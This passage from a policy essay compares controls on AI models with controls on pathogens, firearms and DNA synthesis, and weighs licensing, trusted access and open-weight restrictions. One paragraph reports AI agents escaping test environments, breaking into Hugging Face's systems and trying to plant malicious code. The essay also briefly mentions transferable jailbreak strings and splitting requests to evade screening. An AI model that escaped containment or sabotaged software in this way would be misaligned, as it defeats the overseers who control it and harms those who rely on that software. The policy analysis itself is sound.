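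The companies have a reason to choose carefully, because misuse could damage their reputation or lead to regulation. They also have commercial interests. Axios noted that selective access let both companies keep hacking tools from the wrong people and still profit from the tools, as they considered selling shares to the public. A developer might favour a large customer, or exclude a firm that competes with its own security products. Even if the developer acts in good faith, an excluded firm can't easily tell whether the reason was safety or business.

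Institutional checks also favour people at well-known institutions. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its September 2026 report on suspected misuse in biology, concluded that protecting sensitive content would require "account and institutional signals" to verify users. A university affiliation is useful evidence because the university can vouch for its staff and discipline them. But a scientist between jobs or at a new company may have nobody to vouch for them, and a reviewer in California may know little about a small institute in Uganda.

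Price is a further obstacle. Anthropic offers a subscription plan for scientists, but whoever registers must be a principal investigator, the head of a research group, or the equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution. Other researchers can apply for credits of up to $50,000 per project. These offers reduce what researchers pay, but they don't remove the restrictions on biology and chemistry.

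Countries with fewer laboratories and weaker health systems may have the most to gain from an AI model that can help with an outbreak. A February 2026 proposal by more than 100 researchers to restrict some new pathogen data said governments should ensure that biosecurity concerns don't exclude researchers from "less wealthy institutions or nations", according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Including these researchers would take money and staff, for instance to check applicants in languages other than English and to provide secure computers to laboratories that can't afford them.

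### The case for and against public licensing

A public agency could decide who may use the most dangerous capabilities, as governments already do for select agents and, in some states, handguns. The agency would have no product to sell, and lawmakers could require it to publish its criteria, meet deadlines, explain refusals and hear appeals. It could also search criminal and intelligence records that companies can't see. One licence could be valid with every developer, so a small laboratory wouldn't have to apply several times.

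The researchers who proposed the data restrictions point out that government programmes in the United States and Europe already control access to sensitive personal data while letting scientists use it for medical research. These programmes are a precedent for restricting access without stopping research, though an AI model changes much faster than a medical database.

One of the main objections to government licensing is that it could be slow. Anthropic aims to decide on the simplest applications for security work in two days, whereas Hensley's new colleagues waited months for laboratory clearance. Government restrictions can also be crude, as when the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 excluded people by nationality. Officials might also refuse applicants for political reasons, and a scientist who lost a licence valid with every developer couldn't get access from another one.

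The anonymous biologist fears that warnings from AI companies will lead to harsh regulation and slow the search for new treatments. The post criticises Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for proposing that government regulate AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model that presents unacceptable risks. That proposal concerns which models a company may release, and a government could adopt it without licensing individual users, or license users without adopting it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, makes a narrower case for public involvement, telling Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

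A law could also leave individual decisions with the companies but require them to publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and offer an independent appeal. This would address much of the concern about favouritism without making applicants wait for a government decision. Unless officials also checked the names of people seeking the riskiest capabilities, it would be less effective at finding dangerous applicants, because companies would lack the government's records.

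Neither arrangement would automatically help researchers abroad. A US agency would find it hard to check a Ugandan virologist's background and would answer to American voters if it made a mistake, so it would have good reason to refuse access. Governments could agree to recognise one another's checks, but they would first have to trust how the others carried them out.

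## Which lessons from pathogens and firearms carry over to AI?

A licence for AI users would borrow from systems that governments already run for pathogens and guns. How well the borrowed rules would work depends on which features AI models share with pathogens and guns. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas collects 55 comparisons with AI, including electricity and nuclear weapons. He argues that a comparison can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But the choice of comparison affects what people focus on, so those who call AI a weapon tend to think about its spread and about terrorism, and those who call it the new electricity about its many uses and who profits from them.

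Maas warns that a comparison can mislead by leaving out an important feature of the technology or suggesting one it lacks. Both mistakes are easier to notice when the comparison covers one feature at a time. The figures for pathogens and guns in the table below are for the United States.

| Feature | Select agents | Firearms | Served model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Low, for someone with a live sample and laboratory skill | High for factory guns, low for gun files | Almost nothing for someone who steals the weights | Almost nothing |
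| Suppliers | 230 registered organisations, plus nature | Tens of thousands of dealers, plus private owners | A few developers | A few developers at first, then anyone with a copy |
| Legitimate users | About 9,000 approved people | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions, few of whom need the dangerous capabilities | Unknown |
| Can officials list the dangerous item? | Mostly, by name | Mostly, by design | Only roughly, by topic or test result | By name, until someone alters a copy |
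| Visibility of use | Inspections and reports | Almost none after the sale | Every request | Almost none |
| Can anyone withdraw access? | Yes, except to hidden samples | Yes, with difficulty | Yes, within hours | No |
| Speed of change | Years | Decades | Months | Months |
| Other things an attacker needs | Equipment to grow and spread the agent | Ammunition | Materials and skill for a biological attack, little for hacking | The same, plus a computer that can run the model |

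### Which controls do these features favour?

Controls on possession fail when copying is easy. Someone who shares a model's weights still has them, unlike someone who sells a rifle. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that a model's weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Such easy copying favours controls before release. It also means that the weights of a model offered through a server resemble the two authorised stocks of smallpox virus, because a single loss of control could be permanent.

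The harder it is for a developer to withdraw access, the more cautious it must be at the start. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order, whereas Australia's buyback recovered only about a fifth of the country's guns. The developer of a served model can therefore release it with imperfect safeguards and tighten them later. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but Seger and colleagues point out that malicious users have good reason to keep the old one.

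Regulating suppliers makes sense when there are few of them. Few companies can train a leading AI model, so a government could supervise all those in its territory. Once a model is released openly, anyone with a copy can pass it on, as a private gun owner can pass on a gun. Some control remains over the largest models because most people have to rent the computers that run them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. But it also says that the French company Mistral released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that a government could order to delete the file.

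The developer of a served model can block dangerous capabilities by default and vet only the people who ask for them, rather than all of the model's many legitimate users. That option doesn't exist for open weights, so a government that wants to restrict an open-weight model has to restrict all of its uses, including the harmless ones.

The select agent list works because organisms have names and laboratories can identify them. AI has no standard threshold for a dangerous capability, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the controls at each point between a model and a finished organism. Governments have used a model's size or training computation as a substitute. But NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its 2024 report, notes that people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults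 with models well below the size in the US definition of a dual-use model. Specialised biology models can also be dangerous despite being small. These cases favour testing what each model can do over listing models by size.

Lists of pathogens can still help a developer decide what a served model should withhold. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions that checks whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, has a separate category for material on the most dangerous select agents. A developer could use this category to withhold such material even from verified researchers.

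When a technology changes quickly, a list that officials revise slowly goes out of date. The latest select agent revision took about 58 months, from the first request for comments to the date it took effect. AISI estimates that open models took four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so the revision took at least eight times as long. The machine-gun law that Congress wrote in 1934 still makes sense because guns work in much the same way as they did then. AI rules need criteria that officials can apply to a new model without rewriting the rules.

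If an attacker needs materials as well as an AI model, governments can control the materials instead. This approach supports DNA screening in biology but offers little help against hacking, where most of the remaining defences are in the target's own systems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper about AI systems that carry out research, recommends limiting what such systems can buy or synthesise by themselves and fitting laboratory machines with safety devices that work independently of the software.

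### A served model and a DNA supplier

The closest comparison here to a company that serves an AI model is a DNA supplier that screens its orders. Both see a request before they fulfil it, can check the customer as well as the content, and can refuse. Both may also lose business to competitors that check less carefully.

A customer can evade DNA screening by splitting a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and ordering them separately. A user can likewise split a dangerous question to an AI model into several harmless-looking ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore lists combining a customer's orders among a DNA company's duties. An AI developer can also combine a user's requests, but only if the user keeps to one account and one company.

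The comparison becomes weaker when the supplier has to recognise a dangerous request. A DNA order is a sequence written in four letters, which software can compare with known genomes. AI tools can disguise a dangerous protein, but the redesigned sequence still has to produce something that works. A question to an AI model can be phrased in far more ways, including in another language or as part of a story. Its wording can also change how the model behaves, as in a jailbreak, whereas a DNA sequence doesn't change the rules the screening software applies.

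DNA suppliers also have more time to check an order than AI developers have to check a request. DNA takes days to make and ship, so a supplier can hold a suspicious order while an employee calls the customer's laboratory. AI users expect an answer in seconds, so a developer has to let software decide whether to answer most requests and review some of those decisions after the user has the answer.

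Refusal by a served model will often prevent less harm than refusal by a DNA company, even if both screen requests with equal accuracy. A molecule that a DNA company refuses to supply is hard to make at home, but the information a model withholds may be in a textbook or available from an open-weight model.

The history of DNA screening is a warning to AI developers that a company's controls can fail in ways its policies don't reveal. Under the voluntary system, nearly every supplier in one test shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September 2026, found no binding system for verifying the controls on either DNA synthesis or access to models. The US government has since adopted such a system for the DNA suppliers of federally funded laboratories, but it has no equivalent for checking whether AI companies vet their users properly.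 Test purchases by outsiders would be one way to find out.

### An open-weight model and a printable gun file

Printable gun files spread the way open weights do. Once a publisher gives away the file, anyone can copy it and nobody can recall it, so the authorities can only pursue websites, users and equipment.

Pressure on a publisher can still have some effect. Defense Distributed set out to make gun files available to everyone. According to the court record in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), it now screens visitors to its website. It excludes people outside the United States. It also excludes people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence, because of the state's law against distributing gun files to people without a manufacturer's licence. But people it turns away can look for copies elsewhere.

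The same case could affect how far a US government can restrict model weights. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in February 2026 that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional computer code with no actual or intended expressive use. It did not decide that gun files fall into that category. It dismissed the case because Defense Distributed had not given enough detail about what its files expressed.

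In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected without further evidence of expression. The court told New Jersey in September to respond to the petition, though that doesn't mean it will take the case (Edwards, 2026).

Model weights may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than the encryption code in the court cases of the 1990s. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while weights are billions of numbers that mainly instruct a computer and in which even a skilled engineer can't read ideas. He allows that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using AI models at all. Some people who sent comments to NTIA argued instead that publishing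 weights is protected speech, so the question remains open.

Banning an AI model would sacrifice far more benefits than banning a gun file. A gun file produces a gun, but most people who download model weights want to write software, translate documents or do something else harmless. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) calls AI a general-purpose "enabling" technology and contrasts it with nuclear weapons. Open weights can also help defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems.

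Other differences make open weights more dangerous. In the United States, most criminals could get a gun from an acquaintance, so a printed pistol adds little. But a new open-weight model may be better than anything the user could otherwise get without supervision. Users can also retrain it to add dangerous abilities that it lacked at release.

An open-weight model can also weaken the safeguards of other models, whereas publishing a gun design file doesn't make other people's guns less secure. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

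### Trusted access, gun permits and FBI checks

Trusted access programmes, gun permits and the FBI check for select agents all require people to be vetted before they get access. But the evidence that permits save lives, such as the fall in gun deaths after Connecticut introduced them, is almost no help in estimating how many attacks a trusted access programme would prevent. Permits may work partly by delaying people in a quarrel or a short crisis, whereas someone planning a biological attack can wait two weeks for a company's decision.

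The FBI check is a closer match because it also covers a small group of specialists and aims to prevent rare, deliberate attacks. But the FBI can search government records, while a company relies mostly on documents from the applicant. The FBI's approval also applies to work in a particular registered laboratory, where guards and colleagues can see who comes in, whereas a login can work from anywhere. *BioTIER* lists obstacles to giving researchers special access to AI models, including shared credentials, faked identities and differences in how well institutions supervise their staff.

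None of these systems can reliably determine what a person intends. *BioTIER* makes the same point about verified access to AI. The clearest warning from the select agent programme is the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. A trusted access programme should therefore supervise people after approving them.

AI developers can monitor how people use a model after granting access, which gives them an advantage over the officials who control access to guns and pathogens. After issuing a gun permit, the police usually learn nothing about how the owner uses the gun unless someone reports a crime. FBI approval to work with select agents lasts three years. A developer can check whether a vaccine researcher's requests still look like vaccine research and, if they don't, suspend the account the same day. But the researcher has less protection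 against an unfair decision, because access comes from a contract rather than a legal right.

### Watching every use, and tools that act

The developer of a served model can watch every use of it, and so can detect a pattern that no single request would reveal. Banks monitor customers' transactions in a similar way. Gun makers and DNA suppliers cannot watch every use of their products, and the controls on pathogens and guns include no similar monitoring. If a customer wants to retrain a served model through the developer's own service, the developer can also inspect the training data, as Seger and colleagues note.

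Monitoring has drawbacks even when it works. NTIA points out that open weights let hospitals and financial companies use AI without sharing confidential data with the developer. Closer monitoring of models hosted by developers gives such organisations another reason to choose open ones, which nobody monitors for misuse. People who review flagged requests all day may also stop looking carefully. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that human review can become "perfunctory".

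Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A chatbot might judge a user's intent better if it could see their search history. But this would give AI systems more access to sensitive data and more authority over people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that would increase the dangers the safeguards are supposed to reduce.

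The other new feature is that an AI agent can itself exceed its permissions, whereas a gun cannot act on its own. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. MacCarthy describes two other incidents. In one, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, and in the other, the open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped its test environment.

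Vetting users doesn't stop an AI agent from doing something nobody asked for, even when the user is honest. The closest precedent is laboratory containment, which is meant to keep organisms from escaping even when nobody intends to release them. But unlike bacteria, which can only pass through gaps that happen to exist, an agent can try one route after another and change its approach when one fails. Developers therefore have to limit what an agent can access and require a person to approve dangerous steps, even when the user has passed every check.

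### The dispute over non-proliferation

*Non-proliferation* comes from nuclear policy and means limiting how many people or countries obtain a capability. Applied to AI, it can mean licences for building powerful models, export controls or a ban on releasing the weights of certain models. In 2023, Seger and colleagues made an influential case for a limited version. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then, but argued that some future models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially".

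Their argument depends on flaws being harder to fix in AI models than in ordinary software. When a programmer publishes code, others can find a flaw, repair it and distribute the repair, so openness usually helps defenders more than attackers. Researchers often don't know how to fix a dangerous behaviour in an AI model, and any fix they find won't reach every copy. Maas, discussing the comparison with computer security, makes the related point that if a model helps criminals deceive people, a software update can't make the public less gullible.

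Seger and colleagues recommend that developers test what a model could do after a malicious user retrains it, as well as how it behaves at release. For risky models, they suggest releasing in stages or giving researchers supervised access. They want governments to enforce these measures when the stakes are high enough. They also expect that some restricted models could become safe to release later, as society's defences improve.

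NTIA took a more cautious position in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. It found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, and prepare to impose restrictions if necessary. Restrictions would reduce outside scrutiny of models and might drive investment to other countries. The industry's 2026 letter in favour of open weights similarly warns against "premature restrictions" that push innovation overseas, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*.

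Nobody can reverse the open release of an AI model, so the case for waiting for evidence is weaker than it is when a government can reverse its mistakes. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious risk might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. Its approach therefore works only if someone tests models before release. MacCarthy reported in August 2026 that the US government's voluntary review of AI models apparently left out open-weight models, for which early testing matters most.

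Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation almost entirely. Like Toner, they expect that governments will need ever wider surveillance to enforce it as training costs fall, and they add that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also think that restrictions make society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a restricted model leaks, a society that relied on the restriction will have few other defences. They favour *resilience*, preparing to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from.

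Part of their argument looks weaker now than it did in 2025. DNA screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins until its makers updated it, which weakens the claim that existing defences against bioterrorism would also work against attackers with AI. They also expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders. Project Glasswing's partners did find flaws quickly, but open-source maintainers were slow to fix them.

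The two authors refined their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. They estimate that restrictions on AI can gain a few months at most, which they accept may help in the short run. They also support better screening of DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which are access controls too. So their disagreement with Seger and colleagues is mainly about where to control access.

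They also propose three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification: it acts on harm that people expect but haven't yet seen, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 seems to fit all three, at least on Anthropic's account. A law requiring every developer to test its models before release would still be precautionary, but it would go through Congress.

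MacCarthy thinks imperfect enforcement is as weak an objection to banning the weights of dangerous AI models as it is to gun control. He points out that governments also ban child sexual abuse images and copyright infringement, although they can't stop every offender. A ban would push dangerous models into hidden parts of the internet and keep most ordinary companies and users away from them.

This is a good reply to the idea that a law must work perfectly to be worth having. But how much an imperfect ban would achieve depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose a ban stops 90% of casual misusers but only 20% of determined ones. If 10,000 people would casually use a model to make fake sexual images of someone they know, the ban stops 9,000. If five people would use it to plan a biological attack, the ban stops one, and the other four still have the full capability. Gun laws can save many lives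 while failing to stop the most determined killers, because many people who shoot someone have not planned it for long. The success of gun control therefore supports MacCarthy's argument better for common, impulsive misuse of AI than for a carefully planned catastrophe.

MacCarthy wants the United States to reach foreign developers and users by cooperating with China on narrow shared risks and by letting AI models into the American market only if they meet its safety rules. A similar condition on market access may work for DNA, since a foreign supplier that ignores American rules could lose paying customers. It would have less influence over a developer that gives its model's weights away, because Americans can download them without buying anything. That developer would still have income to lose if it charged American businesses for running the model.
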